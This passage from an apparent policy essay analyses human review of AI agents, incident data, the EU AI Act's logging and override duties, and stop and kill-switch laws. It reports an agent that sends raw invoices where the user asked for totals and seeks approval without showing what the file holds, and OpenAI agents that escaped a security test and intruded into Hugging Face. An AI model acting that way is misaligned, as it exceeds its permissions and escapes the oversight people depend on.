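Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because people also approve harmful actions when the request leaves out what makes them harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices.

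Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. They compared four screens, three of which appear here.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

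Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The study was small, so the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. If only 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests were unsafe, reviewers with the best screen would catch about three more of them than reviewers with the short description, but would also refuse nearly 60 more safe requests. That might be worthwhile if an unsafe request could leak customers' data and a refusal only made the agent ask again.

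Some people would rather set rules in advance than decide on each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect users better, with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of the requests that went too far (96 of 238). A second group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved 67 per cent of the requests that went too far. Overall, their rules blocked fewer of these actions than case-by-case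 approval did.

Yan's definition of overreach is stricter than many users' would be. Nearly nine in ten participants who judged every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which some people would consider helpful. But a third of them also let it read their private messages. Participants in every group reported feeling in control, including the group whose rules protected them least.

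### What 1,213 recorded incidents show

Experiments test whether a person reacts to one bad output. Perez's study of incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, also gives evidence of how often anybody stops a harmful system in real life. Perez developed his coding rules on 80 incidents, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance, and decided many of the hardest cases himself.

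This left 1,213 incidents in which AI was central. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers accounted for the rest.

In 340 of the 972 cases where the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it by existing means but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing. Perez classified the gap as legal if nobody had the authority to stop the system or make others stop it, and as technical if engineers would have had to build a way to stop it. The balance depended heavily on the type of harm.

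| Type of harm | Missing authority | Missing technology | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

So an improved off switch would have done little about most of the economic or informational harms, but it might have helped with many of the physical ones.

These percentages do not describe AI systems in general, because the database contains reported harms and an override that prevents harm is unlikely to be reported. The two models also agreed in only about 60 per cent of cases on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed the classification of five. The share of legal gaps is high partly because he attributed deepfakes and similar content to missing legal duties. Many of those cases would count as technical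 gaps if they were attributed to the lack of reliable detection software instead.

Even the meaning of "stop" is debatable. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count. A shopping mall docked its security robots days after one ran into a small child, so that case is listed as having no stop. Yet Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and that counts as a stop, although it also came after the harm.

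### Who takes the blame

If reviewers often fail, a rule that requires human review may give false comfort. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green also argues that policies built on the assumption that people can do this make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and that vendors and agencies can then shift the blame for failures to the person assigned to oversee the system. Policymakers have not moved far from this approach. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current US proposals for government AI.

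In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator who takes the blame instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

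The Tempe crash is a good test of both arguments. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to reduce false alarms, so the warning sounded about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode.

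Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage.

In March 2019, a county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

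Much of this supports Green's argument, although he was writing about governments. Few people would have allowed software that could not recognise a pedestrian outside a crossing to drive on public roads without a safety driver. Her presence made the tests look acceptable, but Uber had done little to make sure that she could do the job. The criminal law then punished her and nobody at the company. Uber did not escape blame outside the criminal courts. It settled with Herzberg's family, and the NTSB severely criticised its safety culture.

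Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had a steering wheel and a brake, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. If Vasquez had watched the road but waited for the car's warning, she would have had 0.2 seconds to react, which is too short for anyone. She could therefore have overridden the car in time only if she noticed the danger before it warned her. She had no say over the one-second delay, the disabled automatic braking or the missing second crew member. It seems fair to blame her for looking at the phone, but unfair to let that decide who was responsible for everything else.

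### Making review work better

Training reviewers is the usual response to such failures, but the Pakistani trial shows that general training in AI is not enough to protect people from its errors. Training on the particular decision might help more. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm are worth considering. The professionals in the Commission's experiment wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on how their decisions turned out. Without feedback, the bank's officer could reverse 38 sound decisions every month and never find out. But experience may not be enough either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after using it repeatedly and being told how it worked.

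The evidence for limiting workload is better, at least for agents. If people refuse dangerous commands less often as they see more prompts, an employer can ask them about fewer actions or give them shorter sessions. The kind of question also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. Plans may be worse than individual actions, or give people more to disagree with. But a user who sees a whole plan is also more likely to notice a problem, such as the agent sending raw invoices to an auditor.

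Employers can also test their reviewers by planting harmless errors, as Anthropic did. Walter (2023) argues for using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The test should include correct decisions as well as wrong ones, to show how many correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides. It also needs enough planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors in the long run would catch at least three out of five nearly a third of the time, and would look better than she is.

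Green wants to put the main duty on the organisation, because a test is of little use if the employer can ignore the result. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. A democratic body would then have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Commission's experiment, also concludes that individual oversight is not enough. It recommends that organisations monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and give decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

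Organisations are better placed than their employees to find out whether overrides improve decisions. No judge could tell from a single case whether she belonged to the 10 per cent who improved on the algorithm, but a court with several years of records could. It might then ask for written reasons from judges whose overrides kept making decisions worse, though it would have to do so without undermining their independence. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to give its overseers enough time and resources as well as clear responsibilities, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

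Some reviewers can still be blamed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who expected to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, so removing all prospect of blame could make reviewers less careful. But an organisation can hold its reviewers to account before anyone is hurt. Uber could have watched its footage, seen drivers looking at their phones, and put the second person back in the car.

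## What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will make employers partly responsible for whether human oversight works. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies its heaviest duties to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices.

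The bank's scoring software would be high-risk under the AI Act. Its email agent probably would not be, unless the bank also used it to evaluate applicants. The Act's rules on logging and stopping would not apply to the email that leaked a customer's salary, though data protection law still would.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

| Duty | Who owes it | Article | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
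| Build the system to record events automatically | Provider | 12 | Which events, for most systems |
| Keep the logs under its control | Provider and deployer | 19 and 26 | How long, beyond six months |
| Design the system so that people can override and stop it | Provider | 14 | What counts as a safe state |
| Assign competent overseers | Deployer | 26 | How much time they need for each case |
| Suspend use if the system may present a risk | Deployer | 26 | When use may resume |

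The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

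The three purposes do not include justifying a decision to the person it affected. Article 86 gives someone in the loan applicant's position a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but Article 12 does not require the log to contain what she would need to check that explanation. Zhao points out that Article 12 also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. If the bank claimed that an officer reviewed every refusal, a log of scores and software versions could comply with Article 12 without showing whether the claim was true.

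*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads the article more strictly, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is good advice, given how often reviewers approve what they should refuse. It is less secure as a reading of the law, because lawmakers required the names of human verifiers only for biometric systems, which suggests that other providers may leave them out. A court could still decide that a deployer cannot monitor a system properly without those names.

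Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. The deployer has the same duty for the logs it controls. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period, and banks keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. Six months can be too short for a lawsuit. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs began asking for crash data four years after the crash. A company that had deleted its logs after six months would have to argue that six months was appropriate.

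None of these articles requires a hash chain or a copy of the log outside the company's control. A bank could therefore meet its record-keeping duties with a log that its own staff could rewrite.

### The power to override and the duty to suspend

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the deployer's overseers to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The overseers must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

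These powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a particular system needs less oversight. They cover the system's output and operation, but not the consequences of its decisions. For example, the bank must be able to overturn the system's refusal and approve the applicant, but Article 14 gives her no remedy if the seller has already sold the house.

The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders, a warning made no measurable difference, which suggests that this safeguard is weak on its own. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

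The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers most of what a person needs to override a system, but it covers time only if "support" includes it. An employer that gave a trained officer 12 seconds for each decision would struggle to show that she had the necessary support, although the Act sets no minimum time.

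Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The duty to suspend is less clear for banks. The Act treats a financial institution's "monitoring obligation" as fulfilled if it follows the governance rules in financial law. Because the suspension duty is in the same subparagraph as the monitoring duty, a bank might argue that financial law also determines when it must suspend its scoring software.

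Perez points out that no public authority can use the stop that Article 14 requires. Authorities can instead order an operator to correct a system that breaks the rules, withdraw it from the market or recall it, within fifteen working days at most. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. If the operator does nothing, the authority must step in itself. This process could work for a biased hiring tool, but it is too slow for a system that does its damage in an afternoon. The European Commission can also make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

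The Act leaves the deployer to organise its own oversight within the company. It does not settle whether an overseer may stop a system over her manager's objection.

The Act has no rule on restarting either, unlike the emergency-stop standard for machines. A bank that suspended its scoring software in March could start using it again in April without showing anyone that the fault was gone. It would have to suspend the software again only if it still had reason to expect a risk.

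### Duties that do not apply yet

The high-risk duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, lawmakers adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to assess and supervise systems.

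The duties will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their designs change significantly after it. A bank could put a scoring system into service in November 2027 and, if nobody changed its design significantly, use it for years without an Article 12 log. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

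The amendment also removes machinery from the Act's main regime. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, human oversight and the provider's log-keeping. Article 26 is not among the rules they must reflect, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine may not have that article's duties to assign competent overseers and suspend use.

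### Standards still in draft

Technical standards are meant to turn phrases such as "appropriate" traceability into specifications. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The first standard written for the AI Act appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, so it does not specify what to log or how to build a stop function.

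The European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European standards body CEN, the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and the standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027. If CEN meets that date, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the standard before the duties begin.

The draft also defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition connects an outcome to a version but leaves out the people who authorised the decision, so a system could be traceable in this sense even if nobody could find out who allowed the applicant's refusal to be sent. It also leaves out the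 deployer, the courts and the affected person as readers of the log.

In other respects the draft goes further than the Act. If a harm would be irreversible, it requires providers to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. Its definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not occur. A system built on this definition could record that an approval never arrived, so an investigator would not have to guess what a gap in the log meant.

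The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, supplies much of the technical detail. Its stated contents are common logging capabilities, requirements and a model for organising the information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European draft builds on the international standard and connects it to the AI Act. The international standard had reached its final draft, the last stage before publication, by June 2026 and was still listed at that stage in September.

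Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, took comments on it until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). A provider designing a stop button today therefore has the wording of Article 14 and an unfinished standard to work from.

### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Rules on stopping AI are scarce outside the EU as well. Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies that govern AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it.

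| Instrument | Who can or must act | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers suspend use, overseers can interrupt, and authorities can withdraw products | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order an operator to end a violation | A breach found by investigation |
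| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers suspend or recall, and state agencies can require it | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers stop illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service | Illegal content, or refusal to correct it |
| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers limit or stop a service, and regulators can order a stop | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a fault |
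| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer disabled the labelling of AI-made content |

The figure of seven out of forty makes binding duties look scarcer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, all aimed at the same problem, and about eleven are voluntary documents, which cannot impose binding duties. Without those two groups, the count is seven out of roughly sixteen. Perez also excluded laws that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI, such as the EU's kill-switch rule for trading algorithms.

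The content of the seven rules supports his conclusion better than their number does. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it runs. The others provide for stopping a service, a flow of content or one customer's use. Under California's licence rule, for example, the same system keeps running for every other customer. None of the seven sets out how to coordinate a stop across the companies that run an agent's model, tools and servers, or when operation may resume. Only China's 2026 measures require anyone to preserve records after a stop.

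Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. State agencies can also require a suspension, whether or not the company has acted.

Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's own safety frameworks commit them to delaying or withholding development or release in some circumstances, but not to building models that someone can stop once they are running.

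### Binding law in South Korea, guidance in Singapore

South Korea's two binding statutes do not guarantee that an AI system can be shut down in an emergency. Under the older statute, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the same article lets the science minister only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an official could order a company to use a function that it was never required to install.

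The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does not correct this. Operators must manage risks and have a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and providers of "high-impact" AI must assign people to oversee it. The minister can order an operator to end a violation, but only after an investigation, which makes the power unsuitable for emergencies. The act mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

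Singapore has no binding AI statute, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) classes the country's governance tools as nonbinding. In January 2026, Singapore issued a framework for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit which tools and data an agent can use, and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions. It also warns that people come to trust an agent too much after it has performed reliably.

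This guidance fits the bank's email agent better than the EU's high-risk rules do, because it is based on what an agent can do rather than on a list of sensitive uses. But the bank could ignore it without penalty. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute but gives nobody an enforceable right. An enforceable right is more useful than the extra detail to an applicant or customer who wants an answer from the bank.

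### American rules without a general AI law

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so the rules come from existing agencies, the states and voluntary documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems, but compliance is voluntary. In September 2026 the president and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not mention halting a system.

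California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people, in areas such as employment, housing and lending. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

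California's regulations do not apply where a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. This exemption gives businesses a reason to make their decisions overridable, but also to describe a hurried reviewer as a careful one. A regulator would need records of the reviews to tell the difference. The loan applicant might gain little from these rules anyway, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial-privacy law covers.

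California's separate rules on employment discrimination require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs.

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets US military policy on autonomous weapons. It binds only the department's own staff, the department can rewrite it, and a person harmed by a weapon cannot sue to enforce it. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

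The directive relies instead on decisions made before and around an attack. Designers must build weapons that finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or seek further instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. For a weapon that acts faster than a person can respond, limits set in advance may be the only realistic form of control. The commander who set them is also easier to identify than one of several operators watching a screen. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so an investigator could struggle to show that a commander had used too little judgement.

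### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models out of use without any law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and offered the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, called Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to do so.

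The government cited national security. Fable 5's safeguards diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and someone had demonstrated a way to bypass them. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

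The absence of harm is not a strong objection, since a stop is meant to prevent harm. Anthropic's point about other models is better, because withdrawing one model achieves little if an attacker can use another. Outsiders cannot properly judge either side's case. The government disclosed no specific security finding and did not publish the directive, so most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic and the press.

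The choice of legal tool also affected who lost access. Export controls distinguish people by nationality, which had little to do with whether the safeguards worked. American users lost access to the models even though the directive did not cover them. An executive order on AI signed a week earlier provided no better tool, since it set up voluntary early access for the government and expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

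After Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July. Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of gradual, evidence-based restart. The government and Anthropic arrived at this one without a rule. Whoever orders a stop also exercises power and should have to account for it, but the Commerce Department gave no public reasons that a court, a user or a competitor could examine.

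### Proposals for a power to stop

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of training, of the model and of every derivative they controlled. The requirement would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

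The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would go further by letting a public official order developers to restrict or stop an AI system. Developers above a certain size would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after an incident of a kind defined in the bill, and the developer would then have to preserve the model and its operating records. The bill had not become law by October 2026, and it does not specify a sequence for applying the four measures.

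The PAUSE Act, another Californian proposal that failed, included a condition for restarting. If a user of a companion chatbot showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do. A restart condition is easier to specify for one conversation than for a model with millions of users.

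To order a stop, officials also need to know whose system to stop. Two days before the Kill Switch bill appeared, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a security test and reached the open internet. About 700 of them had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. If the intrusion had continued during those four days, officials with all the bill's powers would not have known which developer to give the order to.

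## Does accountability presuppose both properties?

Lawmakers who require logs and stop functions often assume that nobody could answer for an AI system without them. They rarely spell out the reasoning, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A forum can hold an actor to account for an outcome only if evidence connects the outcome to the actor's conduct.
2. When an AI system produced the outcome, traceability supplies that evidence.
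3. A person can fairly answer only for what they could have affected.
4. Once an AI system is running, a person can affect what it does only by overriding it.
5. Accountability for an AI system's outcomes therefore requires the system to be both traceable and overridable.

A forum needs evidence to hold someone to account, but it can do so without considering whether that person had control, and the result will sometimes be unjust. Suppose the bank dismisses a clerk over an agent's email that she had no means of stopping. She has explained herself, her employer has judged her and she has suffered a consequence, so this is accountability as Bovens defines it. The argument therefore shows at most that fair accountability needs an override.

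### Who defends the argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known version of the argument about control in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He reasoned that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for how they use it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not behave as described in the manual. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due for a harm but no person meets the conditions for it.

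His argument depends more on predicting what the system will do than on being able to stop it, and an override can partly compensate when prediction fails. A bank officer who cannot predict which applicants the software will refuse can still read the refusals before they go out. The gap returns if the system acts faster than she can read.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and to appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

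Despite their names, neither condition mentions a log or a stop button. A scoring system that refused people only for reasons the bank endorsed could satisfy tracking even if nobody could override it. A system with a perfect log would fail the tracing condition if the log led to a manager who never understood what she had approved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore support the argument less than they first appear to. They ask for competent people and well-behaved systems, which records and overrides may help to secure but do not guarantee.

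Nian and colleagues make the boldest claim about evidence, that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, and their formal version has the auditor do so from the log alone, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. A real forum can also question witnesses, test the system or draw conclusions from a party's silence. They also report that partial accountability can survive when conventional logs fail, which is hard to reconcile with auditability being a strict precondition. Kroll makes the more careful claim that if no information links an actor to an outcome, "it is difficult to find the actor accountable".

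### Paying without fault or control

Strict liability is a counterexample. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, even if the cage was sound and nobody could have stopped the animal. The victim must show who kept the tiger but doesn't need a record of how it escaped.

Paying compensation does not explain the conduct that caused the harm, so whether strict liability amounts to accountability depends on the procedure that accompanies it. The EU's new rules on defective products are a good test because they combine liability without fault with duties to produce evidence.

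The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. When the product is an AI system, the records that would prove these things usually belong to the defendant.

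Under the directive, once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Chambers' *Defective by Design* lists two other grounds for the same presumption: a breach of mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that type of harm, and an obvious malfunction in normal use. If the case remains excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

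Suppose an AI heating controller overheats a flat and burns the tenant. The manufacturer hands over everything it has, but it never logged the controller's decisions, so experts cannot establish what the software did that night. If the tenant shows that the trouble began after an update and that other users complained of the same thing, the court may presume both the defect and the causal link, and the manufacturer has no evidence to rebut either presumption. According to the directive's recitals, a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation counts as breaching a mandatory safety requirement, so a missing log can itself be a reason to presume a defect.

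A forum can therefore reach a verdict without a record of what the system did, if the law assigns the burden of proof. This refutes the claim that only traceability can supply what the forum needs. But the tenant's court still doesn't know what went wrong, only who must pay. The manufacturer could compensate her without fixing the same fault in the other flats.

A form of Matthias's worry also remains under the directive, because a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. No one knows how often that defence will succeed for systems that behave in ways their makers did not expect.

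The directive would not compensate the refused loan applicant, because it covers death, injury and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI either, because it compensates only people, not companies.

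The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing. Lawmakers disagree about it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament who said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

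### A defence that California removed

California's AB 316 directly addresses the responsibility gap. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law does not impose strict liability, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was partly at fault.

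The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) concedes that no defendant had ever won with the forbidden argument. It cites an attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

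To decide this small claim about a misleading statement, the tribunal needed only a very short trace, showing what the chatbot had told Moffatt and whose chatbot it was. It did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or whether anyone at the airline could have intervened during the conversation.

Business groups opposed AB 316 because they feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. A late amendment clarified that evidence on causation, foreseeability and shared fault remains admissible. This was fair to defendants, but it also allows the responsibility gap to return, because a company that may not plead "the AI did it" can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do.

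### Proof without disclosure

Companies often resist traceability, arguing that it would expose trade secrets or customers' data. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, shows that a forum can verify some things about a decision without seeing how the organisation made it. The paper uses two cryptographic tools, which the bank could apply as follows.

Before it receives any applications, the bank fixes its lending rule P, for example "refuse anyone who scores below 620". It picks a long random number r and publishes

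c = H(P ‖ r)

The notation is the same as for a hash chain, and the published value c is called a commitment. The bank cannot later change 620 to 640, because it could not find an r that makes the new rule match c. Outsiders cannot work out the rule from c, but if r were left out of the hash, they could hash every plausible cut-off and see which one matched.

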